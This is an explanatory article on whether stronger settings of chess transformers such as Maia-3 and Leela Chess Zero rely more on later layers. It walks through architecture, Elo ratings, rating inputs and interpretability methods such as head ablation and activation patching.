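# Do stronger game-playing transformers use deeper layers, and how can it be measured?

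## Layers, attention heads and playing strength in a chess network

A chess transformer is a neural network that scores every possible move in a position. It processes the position through a series of layers that all have the same structure. Language models have the same basic design but process words instead of squares. Chess is convenient for studying this design because each position has few legal moves and a strong engine can grade each of them.

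The most direct test so far of whether better play draws more on later layers is *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026), by a researcher at the Salk Institute. Litman used Maia-3, a network that takes a player's rating as part of its input. The experiment raised that rating without changing the trained network and recorded which layers the score of a move depended on. Much of the other evidence concerns Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine.

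### The royal fork

Most of what follows uses one small position. White has a king on g1, a knight on e2 and a pawn on e3 (the letter gives the column and the number gives the row). Black has a king on g6 and a queen on d5. It is White's turn, and White would be losing badly if the knight could not move to f4, where it attacks the king and queen at the same time. Black cannot block the check, because knights jump, and cannot capture the knight. The black king therefore has to move, and the knight takes the queen.

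A fork is a move that attacks two pieces at once, and a royal fork attacks the king and queen. Litman started with forks because they are unambiguous and moderately complex. His running example is also a knight landing on f4. He needed a definition that a program could apply to thousands of human games, so he counted only moves that capture nothing, land on an adequately defended square, and attack both the enemy king and queen. In the position above, the defender is the pawn on e3. He collected such forks by pawns, bishops, knights and rooks. He left out kings, which can rarely fork anything, and queens, because a queen that forks a queen usually ends in a trade.

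### From the board to a move

The network represents each of the 64 squares with a token, which is a vector, or list of numbers. Maia-3 follows a design that Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) developed for chess in *Chessformer*. Each token starts with twelve entries, one for each kind of piece in each colour. The entry for the piece on that square is 1 and the others are 0. In the example, these entries record a white knight on e2 and are all zeros for f4. Each of the seven previous positions adds another twelve entries, and the two players' ratings add two vectors of 128 numbers, which are the same for every square. That makes 12 × 8 + 2 × 128 = 352 numbers per square. A learned linear map then turns them into the vector that the layers work on, which has 512 entries in the version of Maia-3 that Litman studied.

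Every layer has two parts, and the first is attention, which moves information between squares. It consists of several attention heads working in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, set out the calculation for one head. Write $x_i$ for the vector on square $i$. The head computes

$$e_{ij} = \frac{(x_i W^Q)(x_j W^K)^T}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{ik})}, \qquad z_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,(x_j W^V)$$

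If $i$ is f4, the first expression compares f4 with every square $j$ on the board and gives each comparison a number, using $d$, the length of the vectors, to keep the numbers in a reasonable range. The second turns the 64 numbers into weights that sum to one. The third adds up the information from each square, in proportion to its weight, and passes the result to f4. A head that puts nearly all its weight on squares a knight's move away would therefore pass f4 the information that an enemy king is on g6 and an enemy queen is on d5.

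Heads of roughly this sort exist. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) inspected the heads of a Leela network by hand and found that, out of 360, 22 follow knight moves, 27 follow bishop moves and 29 follow rook moves. The Chessformer design makes such patterns easier to learn by adding a second term, the geometric attention bias, to $e_{ij}$. The network computes this bias from a compressed summary of the whole board. In one example from Monroe and colleagues, a white rook stands on c1. The ordinary comparison picks out important pieces, the bias picks out squares a rook's move away, and together they pick out a pinned black knight on c5.

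The older chess networks used convolutions, which pass information only between neighbouring squares. Lc0's (Leela Chess Zero's) *Transformer Progress* explains that information about a piece on h8 therefore needs at least seven steps to reach a1. An attention head covers that distance in one step, so a chess transformer does not need its later layers to see across the board. Later layers do, however, allow it to work on the results of earlier ones. Monroe and Chalmers noticed a kind of head that attends to whichever pieces can move to a given square, and found it only in the second half of the stack. They suggest that it relies on information about piece movement that the early layers have already gathered.

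The second part of a layer is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small feed-forward network that processes each square separately. Once attention has moved information about the king and queen to f4, the MLP could combine it into something like "a knight here would fork them". Only an experiment can show whether a trained network does it this way, and in which layer.

Both parts of a layer add their output to the vector they read instead of overwriting it, and the running total is called the residual stream. An early layer's contribution therefore stays available to all later layers, and researchers can subtract one head's contribution and see how the moves change. In the Leela network, the stream is not quite a simple sum, because the network rescales it after each step. Layers are numbered from 0 at the input, and L5H2 means head 2 of layer 5. Litman's version of Maia-3 has 8 layers of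 16 heads, or 128 heads in all.

After the last layer, the network scores each move using a pair of squares. Maia-3 makes one vector from the square a piece leaves and another from the square it moves to, and their scaled dot product is the move's raw score, or logit. The fork's logit comes from the final vectors on e2 and f4. There are 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs of squares. Pawn promotions add 256 moves, with four choices of piece for each of the 64 pairs between the last two rows, which gives the 4,352 moves that Litman counts. Most of these are illegal in any given position.

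A final step, the softmax, turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The resulting distribution over moves is the policy. Suppose that only three moves matter, and that their logits are 5 for the fork and 4 and 2 for the others. The fork then has a probability of about 70 per cent. If the second move's logit rises to 5, the fork's probability drops to 49 per cent, although its own logit has not changed. Litman measures effects on logits because a move's probability can fall when only another move's logit has changed.

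### What a rating measures

Playing strength has a standard unit too. An Elo rating is a number that goes up and down with a player's results, and what counts is the gap between two ratings. For a player rated $D$ points above the opponent, the expected score is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. The international chess federation works from printed tables, and FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system* offers the formula as a close approximation to them. Take a player rated 1700 against one rated 1500. The gap is 200, $10^{-0.5}$ is about 0.316, and $P$ comes to 1/1.316, or 0.76, the same figure that stands in the table of FIDE (2023). Over a hundred games the stronger player should collect about 76 points, perhaps from 60 wins, 32 draws and 8 losses. The ratings then move with the surprise in each result. With the multiplier of 20 that FIDE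 applies to most established players below 2400, the 1500 player would gain 20 × (1 − 0.24), about 15 points, for a win.

Litman's experiment varies Maia-3's rating input from 700 to 2500. He writes that an intermediate player in the US federation might be rated 1200 and a local champion 2100, while online ratings are significantly higher. A person rated 1800 points above their opponent would be expected to win almost every game, since FIDE's table rounds the stronger player's expected score to 1.0 for any gap above 735 points.

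### Two networks with different aims

Monroe and colleagues trained Maia-3 to predict the move a human player chose in a real game, given the position and both players' ratings. The training data came from blitz (fast) games played on the website Lichess between January 2023 and July 2025. Most games on the site are played by people in the middle of the rating scale, so the team resampled them to give all levels equal weight. They also removed moves made in serious time trouble.

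Maia-3 is meant to match human play at a given level, including the mistakes, and *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes the same aim for its predecessor, Maia-2. If most players rated 800 overlook a knight fork, a good Maia model should also overlook it when its rating input is 800. Maia-2 is poorly suited to questions about depth because it has only two transformer layers, set behind a convolutional front end, while Maia-3 has eight.

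It comes in three sizes, with about 5, 23 and 79 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and Litman's main results are from the middle one. On a test set of 884,049 positions, the three models correctly predict the human's move 55.4, 56.6 and 57.1 per cent of the time. Accuracy is limited because people at the same level play different moves in the same position. Monroe and colleagues suspect that accuracy for weak and average players levels off near 50 per cent however good the model is.

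Leela Chess Zero learns from a search instead of from people. In normal use, the engine explores a tree of possible continuations. The network's policy suggests which moves to try first, a second output estimates who is winning in each position reached, and moves that look good receive more visits. The engine then plays the most visited move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) explain that the policy is trained to reproduce the share of visits each move received. The network therefore learns to approximate in one evaluation a result that took the search hundreds. If a search spends 480 of its 600 visits on one move, the training target for that move is 0.8.

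Most of the interpretability work on Leela uses a network called T82, which has 15 layers of 24 heads, vectors of 768 numbers and about 109 million parameters. Jenner and colleagues point out that it learned from searches guided by an earlier network. They also retrained it slightly so that it needs only the current position and no history. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) used the same adapted version. T82 has no rating input and is always meant to choose the best move, so it can't be set to a beginner's level as Maia-3 can.

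The studies discussed here mostly turn search off and let the network choose a move from its policy alone, after a single pass through the layers, so any computation behind the move has to happen within those layers. Maia-3 normally plays this way. Leela is still strong without search. Jenner and colleagues report a Lichess rating above 2600 for the network alone. Sandmann and colleagues also tested the T82 policy on Lichess, with some randomness in its first five moves, and got ratings of 2099 at blitz, 2237 at the slower rapid games and 2306 at the very fast bullet games. Comparing ratings across pools, time limits and set-ups is therefore risky, since these results differ by several hundred points for what is essentially one network.

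### Three meanings of "deep"

A network's depth is its number of layers, which is fixed before training starts. Depth is a poor guide to strength within the families considered here. All three sizes of Maia-3 have eight layers. Leela's BT2, BT3 and BT4 networks each have fifteen, yet Lc0 rates their policies 123, 179 and 270 Elo points above its best convolutional network. More heads, a richer input and wider vectors contributed to those gains.

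A computation can also be deep when the layers that affect a particular output come late in the network. This kind of depth can vary between moves and inputs even though the network stays the same. If removing a head in layer 6 lowers the fork's logit a lot at a rating input of 2000 but barely at 800, then the choice of the fork depends more on layer 6 at the higher rating. Whether stronger play uses deeper layers is a question about this kind of depth.

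Chess players also use "deep" to describe how many moves ahead someone is looking. Jenner and colleagues count this in half-moves, one for each turn of either side. In the example, the knight's check is the first half-move, the king's retreat is the second, and the capture of the queen is the third. A network might represent all three before it chooses the check. Or it might have learned that landing a knight one jump away from both king and queen is usually good, without representing the capture at all. Jenner and colleagues give knight forks as a case where recognising a shape on the board could be enough. Look-ahead need not happen in any particular layer. A network with enough heads could process a sequence of three half-moves in its early layers and use its last layers to evaluate the current position.

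In a stronger network, the layers that affect a move could plausibly be either later or earlier. Stronger play may take more successive steps, each using the result of the one before, so later layers should contribute more. Alternatively, as Tom Griffiths of Princeton told Litman, a more skilled network should recognise patterns such as forks earlier, so that the remaining layers can reuse them.

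## Choosing what makes the player stronger

To test whether stronger players use later layers, an experimenter needs to compare a weaker player with a stronger one. There are five ways to get such a pair, and they differ in what else changes along with strength.

The simplest way to vary strength is to compare two separate networks. Monroe and colleagues ran a tournament without search in which a Leela transformer with 191 million parameters reached a rating of 2374 and a convolutional Leela network of about the same size reached 2096. The transformer has 15 layers and the convolutional network has a depth of 40, so the stronger player has fewer layers. This comparison doesn't support any conclusion about depth, because the two kinds of layer do different work. Networks from one family are easier to compare, but their parts still don't correspond one to one. In the three sizes of Maia-3,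 each head works with 32 numbers and the vectors have 256, 512 and 1,024 entries, which gives 8, 16 and 32 heads per layer. A head such as L5H2 in one size therefore has no counterpart in the others. Comparing networks, as researchers also do with language models, can show whether stronger ones tend to do their work in later layers, but not whether strength is the reason.

A network also gets stronger as it trains, so an experimenter can compare checkpoints, copies saved at different stages of training, to see which layers hold its knowledge as it learns. Checkpoints share the same design but can differ in every weight. Litman describes a study of this kind by McGrath and colleagues (2022) on AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program. They used probes, simple classifiers that read a concept from a layer's activations (the numbers the layer produces). The bishop pair, which means having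 both bishops, showed up most clearly in middle to late layers, late in training.

A single trained network can provide both players if one of them takes its moves from an intermediate layer. *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2025) found that, in a Leela network, players that take their moves from later layers are almost always stronger. Strength depends on depth by design here, because the weaker players are made by skipping the last layers. The comparison therefore measures what each further layer adds, but it can't show whether the complete network relies more on its last layers when it plays better.

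Another option is to add a vector to a network's activations while it plays. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) does this with Chess-GPT, a small language model trained on the written moves of games. Chess-GPT has no rating input, but it forms an estimate of the players' skill because that helps it predict the next move. Karvonen took the difference between its activations on games by strong and weak players and added this "skill vector" during play, which raised the win rate by a factor of up to 2.6. This method shows whether a particular direction in the activations controls strength, without changing the weights or the game. But the experimenter has to choose the size of the vector and the layer where it is added, and a large vector can push the activations outside their range in training.

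Changing the rating input also leaves the weights and the position unchanged, and the network learned to respond to this input in training. Litman knew of no earlier interpretability work that had used this method to study where computation happens. It is the cleanest of the five comparisons, but the rating is only a description of a player, so whether raising it makes the network play better chess has to be tested separately.

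### A straight line from weak to strong

Maia-3 makes the vector for a rating $k$ by mixing two learned vectors, one for a rating of 0 and one for a rating of 5000:

$$e_k = \gamma\, e_{\text{weak}} + (1-\gamma)\, e_{\text{strong}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{5000-k}{5000}$$

At 700, $\gamma$ is 0.86, so the mixture is 86 per cent weak and 14 per cent strong. At 2500, $\gamma$ is 0.50 and the two halves are equal. The same formula can be written as

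$$e_k = e_{\text{weak}} + \frac{k}{5000}\,(e_{\text{strong}} - e_{\text{weak}})$$

which shows that every 100 points move the vector by the same amount in the same direction. Litman's sweep from 700 to 2500 covers 36 per cent of the line. No human has a rating near 5000, so $e_{\text{strong}}$ doesn't correspond to any player in the training data. Monroe and colleagues note that a single number would have carried the same information. They chose vectors because these could later represent individual playing styles as well.

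Every square's input includes both players' vectors, so after the linear map the vector that enters layer 0 on square $i$ is a sum:

$$x_i = b_i + A\,e_k + B\,e_{k'}$$

Here $b_i$ comes from the pieces, $k$ is the rating of the player to move, $k'$ is the opponent's rating, and $A$ and $B$ are the parts of the map that act on the two rating vectors. Raising $k$ from 700 to 2500 adds $0.36\,A(e_{\text{strong}} - e_{\text{weak}})$ to every square, so in the fork example, f4 and an empty corner receive the same addition. If raising the rating affects f4 differently from the corner, or has a larger effect between 700 and 800 than between 2400 and 2500, the layers must create that difference.

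Litman writes of a single Elo input and doesn't say whether the opponent's rating rose along with the player's. The instructions for Litman's analysis library tell the user only to set Elo to a value. The software in CSSLab's *Maia-3*, released by the University of Toronto laboratory that built the network, has one setting that changes both ratings and two more that change them separately. If both ratings rise, the input changes by $0.36\,(A+B)(e_{\text{strong}} - e_{\text{weak}})$, and the network predicts a game between two players rated 2500. If only the player's rating rises, the $B$ term stays fixed and some of the pairings become very uneven. Lichess usually matches players of similar strength, so the network would have seen few such games. People may also play differently against a weak opponent, for example by setting a trap that a strong one would notice. Jiao and colleagues avoided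 the ambiguity in their work on Maia-2 by always setting both ratings to the same value. Repeating Litman's sweep with each rating changed on its own would show how much of the effect comes from each.

The previous positions in Maia-3's input may also reveal the player's skill. Monroe and colleagues found that including seven past positions raised the smallest version's prediction accuracy from 54.0 to 55.4 per cent, with most of the gain at low ratings. They think that earlier moves give information about the player. If an experimenter takes a position from a game between two players rated 900, keeps its history and sets the rating input to 2500, the history still comes from a weak game, which could reduce the effect of the higher rating.

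### Does a higher rating input mean better chess?

A rating input is reliable only where the network had enough examples to learn what it means. Monroe and colleagues balanced the training games over 100-point bands from 600 to 2600, with one further band below and one above, so Litman's sweep stays within the well-covered range. Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, examined inputs above that range. In one middlegame position, Maia-3's most likely move had a probability of 0.65 at an input of 2400 to 2600 and only 0.27 at 3200. All games above 2600 share one band, so the network has little basis for telling 2700 from 3200. *UniMaia* (2026) describes a frozen Leela network with an added rating control. Its play changes smoothly with the rating, but at ratings far below the training range it partly reverts to stronger moves.

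The rating also refers to strength at blitz, where the clock matters. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) compared the largest Maia-3 with a network of the same size that also receives clock information. The network with clock information predicted human moves better by 1.34 percentage points overall and by 4.92 points when players were in severe time trouble. Maia-3's inputs therefore leave out some of what makes people play badly.

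Within the reliable range, most published results measure imitation. Carlson tested the 23-million-parameter Maia-3 on rapid games and found that it predicted 51.9 per cent of moves by players rated 900 to 1200, 54.6 per cent at 1500 to 1800, and 58.8 per cent at 2500 to 2800. The rise suggests that strong players are more predictable. It doesn't show that the network gets stronger, because a network that predicted every move by beginners, blunders included, would score 100 per cent and play terribly. The largest Maia-3 scored 52.1 per cent in the lowest group and 61.2 per cent in the highest, so extra capacity mainly helps to predict strong players. The version that Litman studied therefore imitates players less accurately at the top of his sweep than the largest version would.

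A network that imitates players of a given rating can also be much stronger than they are. *ChessArena* (2025) puts Maia-1100, an early network trained on players rated around 1100, at about 1600 on real chess platforms. One likely reason is that always choosing the most probable move removes individual mistakes. Suppose 40 of 100 players rated 1100 find the knight fork, and 20 choose each of three worse moves. A network that always picks the most probable move will play the fork every time, although most of the players it imitates miss it. If the network instead draws moves at random according to their probabilities, it will play the fork 40 per cent of the time. CSSLab's software allows both methods, so a measured rating for Maia-3 would depend on this setting as well as on the rating input.

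There is better evidence that raising the rating improves the moves themselves. Jiao and colleagues found 2.28 million positions in which Maia-2's preferred move changes from a worse move to the engine's best one as the rating rises, and doesn't change back. In 1.15 million of these, the move it prefers at the lowest rating reduces the player's estimated chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. Because they selected positions where play improves, their results don't measure how much stronger Maia-2 becomes over a whole game.

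Litman's data on Maia-3 support the same conclusion. In positions where a fork was available, he tracked the probability of the most likely move that lets the opponent capture a piece for nothing. As the rating rises from 700 to 2500, this probability falls by more than half in the pawn-, knight- and rook-fork positions and by a third in the bishop-fork positions. However, in 368 of his 500 knight-fork positions, the fork is already the network's first choice at 700 and remains so up to 2500. In these positions, a player that always picks the top move plays no better at the higher rating, and any change in the layers occurs without a change in the move it picks.

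A match between Maia-3 at 700 and Maia-3 at 2500 would be a more direct test. Monroe and colleagues report how well Maia-3 predicts people at each level, but they don't report such a match. Litman's question only requires the higher input to produce the better player, by any margin, and the existing evidence makes it likely that higher inputs in his range produce better moves on average.

Even so, a rating input can only draw on abilities the network has already learned. Carlson took Maia-3's 16 most likely moves and trained a second network to adjust their scores. This network could also use evaluations from the engine Stockfish for players rated 2800 or more, but few positions from players rated 2500 to 2800 had them. It reduced the prediction error (the negative log-likelihood of the moves people played) by 0.46 per cent for players rated 2500 to 2600 and by 21.9 per cent for those above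 3000. In a smaller test on players above 2800, a version without the engine's evaluations improved on Maia-3 by only about half a per cent. Setting Maia-3's input to 3000 evidently doesn't reproduce the calculation that players at that level do. The test can't show whether the same is true at 2500, where Litman's sweep ends, because so few positions at that level had engine evaluations.

### What remains at a low rating

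A weak setting might lack chess knowledge, or it might have that knowledge but use it less. Jiao and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities in Maia-2. They trained probes for 172 concepts, such as whether a piece is under threat or a rook is pinned, and tested them at 11 rating levels. Average accuracy was about 96 per cent after each of the two transformer layers, and for a typical concept the standard deviation across ratings was only 0.57 percentage points. Probes trained at the highest rating were still about 93 per cent accurate at the lowest.

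They then left all of this processing unchanged and retrained only the output layer, which turns the final activations into move scores. They trained a separate output layer for each of 71 concepts, with the best move as the target. In another test, they amplified internal features associated with a concept. The table gives the share of selected positions in which Maia-2 chose the best move.

| Rating input | Ordinary Maia-2 | Features amplified | Output layer retrained |
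|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

Amplifying random features instead gave 16.3 per cent in the lowest band, so the gain to 42.7 per cent depends on which features are amplified. To test whether the retrained output layer had learned new chess from examples at low ratings, Jiao and colleagues trained it only on activations from the highest rating and then used it at the lowest. It still chose the best move 80.0 per cent of the time, so most of the information needed for the better move was present when the network was playing badly.

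These results are limited because the retrained layers are specialized. They did worse on average than the original from the second rating band upwards when Jiao and colleagues tested them on positions for other concepts. The concepts also describe the current board and involve no planning. In the fork example, the knight on e2 isn't attacking anything yet, so the label for a knight fork would be false until the knight reaches f4. A probe can detect existing forks equally well at every rating even if the network is much better at finding new ones at high ratings. It remains unknown whether a weak Maia-3 has already computed the fork on f4.

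So a higher rating needn't make the network work out more about a position. It might instead change how much the information the network already has affects its choice of move. Either effect could change which layers matter.

### Where the control enters

A transformer's layers run in order, so a control can only change the activations that come after it. Maia-3's ratings enter before layer 0, and any of its eight layers can respond. In Maia-2, a convolutional front end processes the board first without knowing the ratings, so nothing in it can depend on skill. The ratings then enter each of the two transformer layers through the attention queries, the part of the comparison that comes from the token receiving information:

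$$Q_\ell = Q_\ell^{\text{pos}} + (e_a \oplus e_o)\,W_\ell^{\text{skill}}$$

Here $e_a$ and $e_o$ are the rating vectors of the player and the opponent, $\oplus$ concatenates them, and $W_\ell^{\text{skill}}$ is a learned matrix for layer $\ell$. In the first transformer layer, the rating can change which tokens a head attends to, but not the information available from each token. That information can differ by rating only in later layers. The output layer doesn't receive the rating directly, so the rating can affect the move only through the activations passed to that layer.

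The entry point doesn't restrict ablation results in the same way. Suppose someone adds a skill vector between layers 4 and 5 of an eight-layer network. Every head in layers 0 to 4 still produces the same output. But removing one of those heads may have a different effect on the fork's logit, because the later layers now combine its output with the added vector. Jiao and colleagues' retrained output layer is an extreme case, since it changes how much each head's output counts towards a move without changing any of the heads.

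A late layer's response to rating in Maia-3 is also easy to overinterpret. The residual stream carries the rating information forward from the input, so a head in layer 7 can use it directly. If that head matters more at a rating of 2500 than at 700, it may be building on additional computation in layers 0 to 6, or it may only be responding to the rating itself.

Repeating Litman's experiment on other networks with a skill control would help, but each has drawbacks. Maia-2 is easy to obtain and has well-studied rating levels, but it has few layers. Its eight tokens also each summarize the whole board, so its attention can't be read square by square.

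Allie is a closer match. It is a transformer with 355 million parameters that reads a game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model reads words. Maia-3 took its formula for mixing weak and strong vectors from Allie. In normal play, Allie adds a search whose length depends on how long it predicts a person would think. An experimenter would have to turn off this search, but doing so barely changes how accurately Allie predicts human moves. Monroe and colleagues give its accuracy as 55.7 per cent without search and 55.9 per cent with it. As with Maia-3's history, the earlier moves can reveal the players' skill and may conflict with the rating.

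KataGo, an engine for the board game Go, also has a network that imitates people. According to Carlson, its inputs include an amateur's rank or, for professionals, the period in which they played. The network is convolutional, so the experiment would have to remove whole blocks of layers instead of attention heads. Unlike Maia-3, it allows a the effect of changing skill, through the rank, to be compared with the effect of changing professional style, through the period. If both changes moved the computation to later layers by the same amount, skill would be a poor explanation for the shift.

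## Measuring depth by removing attention heads

To find out which layers the weaker and stronger players produced by the rating input rely on, Litman uses ablation, which means removing a component and recording how the network's output changes. If removing a head leaves a move's logit unchanged, the head was probably irrelevant, although removing an important head can also have no effect.

### From 128 heads to one number

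For each position in a set, the experimenter picks a target move, such as the knight fork on f4. With the rating input set to 700, the experimenter records the intact network's logit for that move. The experimenter then removes one attention head at a time, from L0H0 to L7H15, rerunning the position and recording the new logit before restoring the head. After testing all 128 heads on every position, the experimenter raises the rating to 800 and repeats the procedure.

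Removing a head means subtracting its output from the residual stream. A layer's attention output mixes the contributions of all its heads, so in *Fork Around and Find Out Part 2* (2026), a post about the smallest version of Maia-3, Litman calculates one head's share from the layer's weights. The later layers then run on the altered stream, so the change in the move's logit includes both the head's direct contribution and its effect through those layers.

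Let $z(p,k)$ be the target move's logit in position $p$ at rating $k$, and $z_{lh}(p,k)$ its logit without head $h$ of layer $l$. With $N$ positions, the change in the logit, the mass of a layer and the centre of mass are

$$\Delta_{lh}(p,k) = z_{lh}(p,k) - z(p,k), \qquad m_l(k) = \sum_h \frac{1}{N}\sum_p |\Delta_{lh}(p,k)|, \qquad C(k) = \frac{\sum_l l\,m_l(k)}{\sum_l m_l(k)}$$

A negative $\Delta$ means the head supported the move. The absolute value of $\Delta$ is the head's causal mass. $C$ is the average layer number, weighted by each layer's causal mass. It would be 0 if all the mass were in layer 0 and 7 if it were all in layer 7.

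Litman used 500 positions for each type of fork and 19 ratings, 100 points apart. Each type of fork therefore required 128 × 19 × 500 = 1,216,000 ablated passes, plus 9,500 passes through the intact network. The network is small, with 23 million parameters, so one pass over the 64 squares takes roughly 3 billion arithmetic operations. A modern graphics card could probably finish all the passes for one type of fork within an hour.

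The large number of positions is necessary because the result from a single one can be extreme. *Chessformer Lens App Demo*, a demonstration of Litman's analysis library, uses the queen sacrifice from Paul Morphy's Opera Game. Removing one of Maia-3's 128 heads destroys its preference for the sacrifice, but this result provides little evidence about how the network chooses moves in general.

There are also two ways to average the centre over positions, and they can give different results. Suppose the fork in one position has a total mass of 1, all in layer 2, and the fork in another has a total mass of 3, all in layer 6. The centres are 2 and 6, so their average is 4. Pooling the masses first, as in the formula above, gives (1 × 2 + 3 × 6)/4 = 5, because positions with large effects then count for more. Litman defines the centre for a single move and gives error bars over positions, which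 suggests that he averaged the centres. A replication should report both averages.

### What moves the centre

The centre of mass describes how the effects are distributed over the layers, but quite different changes can move it by the same amount. The table gives invented masses for three layers, and the other layers have zero mass.

| Case | Layer 2 | Layer 5 | Layer 7 | Centre of mass |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
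| Starting point | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.00 |
| Later layers gain | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 4.53 |
| Layer 2 fades | 0.12 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4.50 |
| All masses double | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 3.00 |

The centre starts at (2 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.1 + 7 × 0.1)/0.8 = 2.4/0.8 = 3. When layers 5 and 7 gain mass and layer 2 loses none, the centre rises by about one and a half layers. It rises almost as far when layer 2's mass instead drops to 0.12 and no later layer gains any. Only the first change fits the phrase "recruits deeper layers". The centre alone doesn't show which change occurred, so a study has to report the masses too, as Litman does.

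Doubling every ablation effect does not move the centre of mass. This is useful because a network that becomes more confident at a higher rating may simply scale up all its logits, which would make every ablation effect larger without changing where the computation happens.

The masses are also not shares of the logit. Suppose that L2H8 finds the valuable pieces, L5H2 uses that information to find a square for the knight, L7H12 uses the result to raise the fork's logit by 1, and each step is useless without the others. Removing any one of the three heads lowers the logit by 1, so each has a mass of 1. The masses sum to 3, and the centre is 4.67. If a single head in layer 7 had raised the logit by itself, the centre would be 7. A chain of steps can therefore have a lower centre than one late step, so the centre of mass doesn't measure how many successive steps a computation takes.

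### What to put in the head's place

Subtracting a head's whole output leaves zero in its place, so Litman's method is a form of zero ablation. Zero ablation can give a large mass to a head that carries no information about the particular position. Suppose a head adds 2 to the fork's logit in every position. Removing it lowers the logit by 2, which gives the head a large mass. Mean ablation instead replaces the output with its average over many positions. Here the average is also 2, so the logit stays the same and the mass is zero. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call mean ablation slightly more principled, since an activation of zero has no special meaning.

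*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) compares several other replacements for a head's output. Its mean ablation uses the average output over 20,000 samples, computed separately for each token position, which in chess would mean for each square. Resample ablation inserts the head's output on another input, drawn at random. Optimal ablation inserts the constant that least damages the network's predictions.

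For a rating sweep, the average should come from runs at the same rating. If it covered all ratings, replacing a head's output at 2500 would also move that output towards its value for a mid-rated player, so the measured change would mix lost information about the board with a change of rating. Zero ablation has a related problem because Maia-3 adds the rating to every square's input, so part of a head's output may depend on the rating and not on the pieces. Zero ablation removes that part too and counts it as mass, and that part could grow as the rating rises.

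Zero can also be far from anything the later layers received in training. For example, a head might always write a value between 9 and 11 to a square, and later heads might learn to work with values in that range. Mean ablation gives them a 10, which is ordinary. Zero ablation gives them a 0, which they never learned to handle, so the fork's logit may fall for reasons unrelated to the lost information. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports a consequence of this in language models, where a reduced network had to keep more of its components to maintain good performance with zero ablation. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for interpreting the models that score language-model answers, classes zero ablation as outside the training distribution by construction and suggests it for cases where no matched pair of inputs is available.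 A simple precaution is to run the experiment both ways, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) did by repeating its main zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation.

Activation patching is more selective because it takes the replacement from a second run whose input differs in one known respect. In the fork example, moving the black queen from d5 to c6 leaves the knight's check intact but ends the attack on the queen. The experimenter runs the model on this altered position, saves the output of L5H2, and inserts it into a run on the original position. If the fork's logit falls, L5H2 carried information that depends on where the queen stands. A head that responds only to the check should produce much the same output in both positions, so patching it should have little effect. Jenner and colleagues applied this technique to Leela by copying the activations of one square in one layer from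 an altered board into the original run.

To study strength, the second run could use the same position at a different rating. Copying a head's output from the run at 700 into the run at 2500 would show how much of the change in the fork's logit passes through that head. Ablation instead measures how much the fork depends on the head at each rating.

The choice of intervention can change where a computation seems to happen. Zhang and Nanda (2023) tested this on the language model GPT-2 XL in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, using prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". They disrupted the prompt, restored the original activations in five neighbouring MLP layers at a time, and measured how far the answer "Paris" recovered. When they added random noise to the landmark's vectors, recovery peaked clearly around layer 16. When they swapped in another landmark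 instead, the peak almost disappeared. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with a swapped landmark.

On some arithmetic tasks, the swap gave the sharper peak. Zhang and Nanda don't claim that the noise results are wrong, but they suspect that noise pushes the network's activations outside their normal range. They found some support in a smaller model, GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Certain heads copy the missing name, and on normal sentences they put an average of 0.58 of their attention on it. With noise, they split their attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Swapping one name for the other preserved the normal pattern, with the names' roles reversed. All this evidence comes from language models, but it is a good reason to doubt any depth result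 based on only one kind of intervention.

### Redundant heads and self-repair

Suppose that L6H1 and L6H4 both detect the fork, and that either head alone is enough to keep its logit at 5. Removing both heads lowers the logit to 3, but removing only one leaves it at 5, so each head gets a mass of zero.

Heimersheim and Nanda compare this arrangement to an OR gate. They recommend the reverse experiment, which disrupts the input so that both heads fail and then restores one head at a time. Restoring either head brings the logit back to 5, so the experiment detects both. But restoration tests whether a head is sufficient, so it misses an early step in a chain where every step needs the others. Removing that step does show that it matters, because removal tests whether a head is necessary.

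Redundancy can even make the centre of mass move in the wrong direction. Suppose that at a rating of 700, layer 2 has a mass of 0.6 and a single head in layer 6, which responds to forks, has a mass of 1. The centre is then 4.5. At 2500, a second head in layer 6 has learned to respond to the same forks. More heads in layer 6 now respond to forks, but removing either one alone has no effect, so the centre falls to 2. Removing heads in pairs would reveal the redundancy. There are 8,128 pairs, so a full sweep would take about 77 million passes. Testing only the pairs among the 20 heads with the most mass, at two ratings, would take 190,000 passes, but it would miss redundant heads that have little effect when removed alone.

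A network may also compensate for the damage that ablation causes. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer made up for part of the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a figure of about 70 per cent from that work. At that rate, removing a head that normally adds 1 to a logit would lower the logit by only 0.3.

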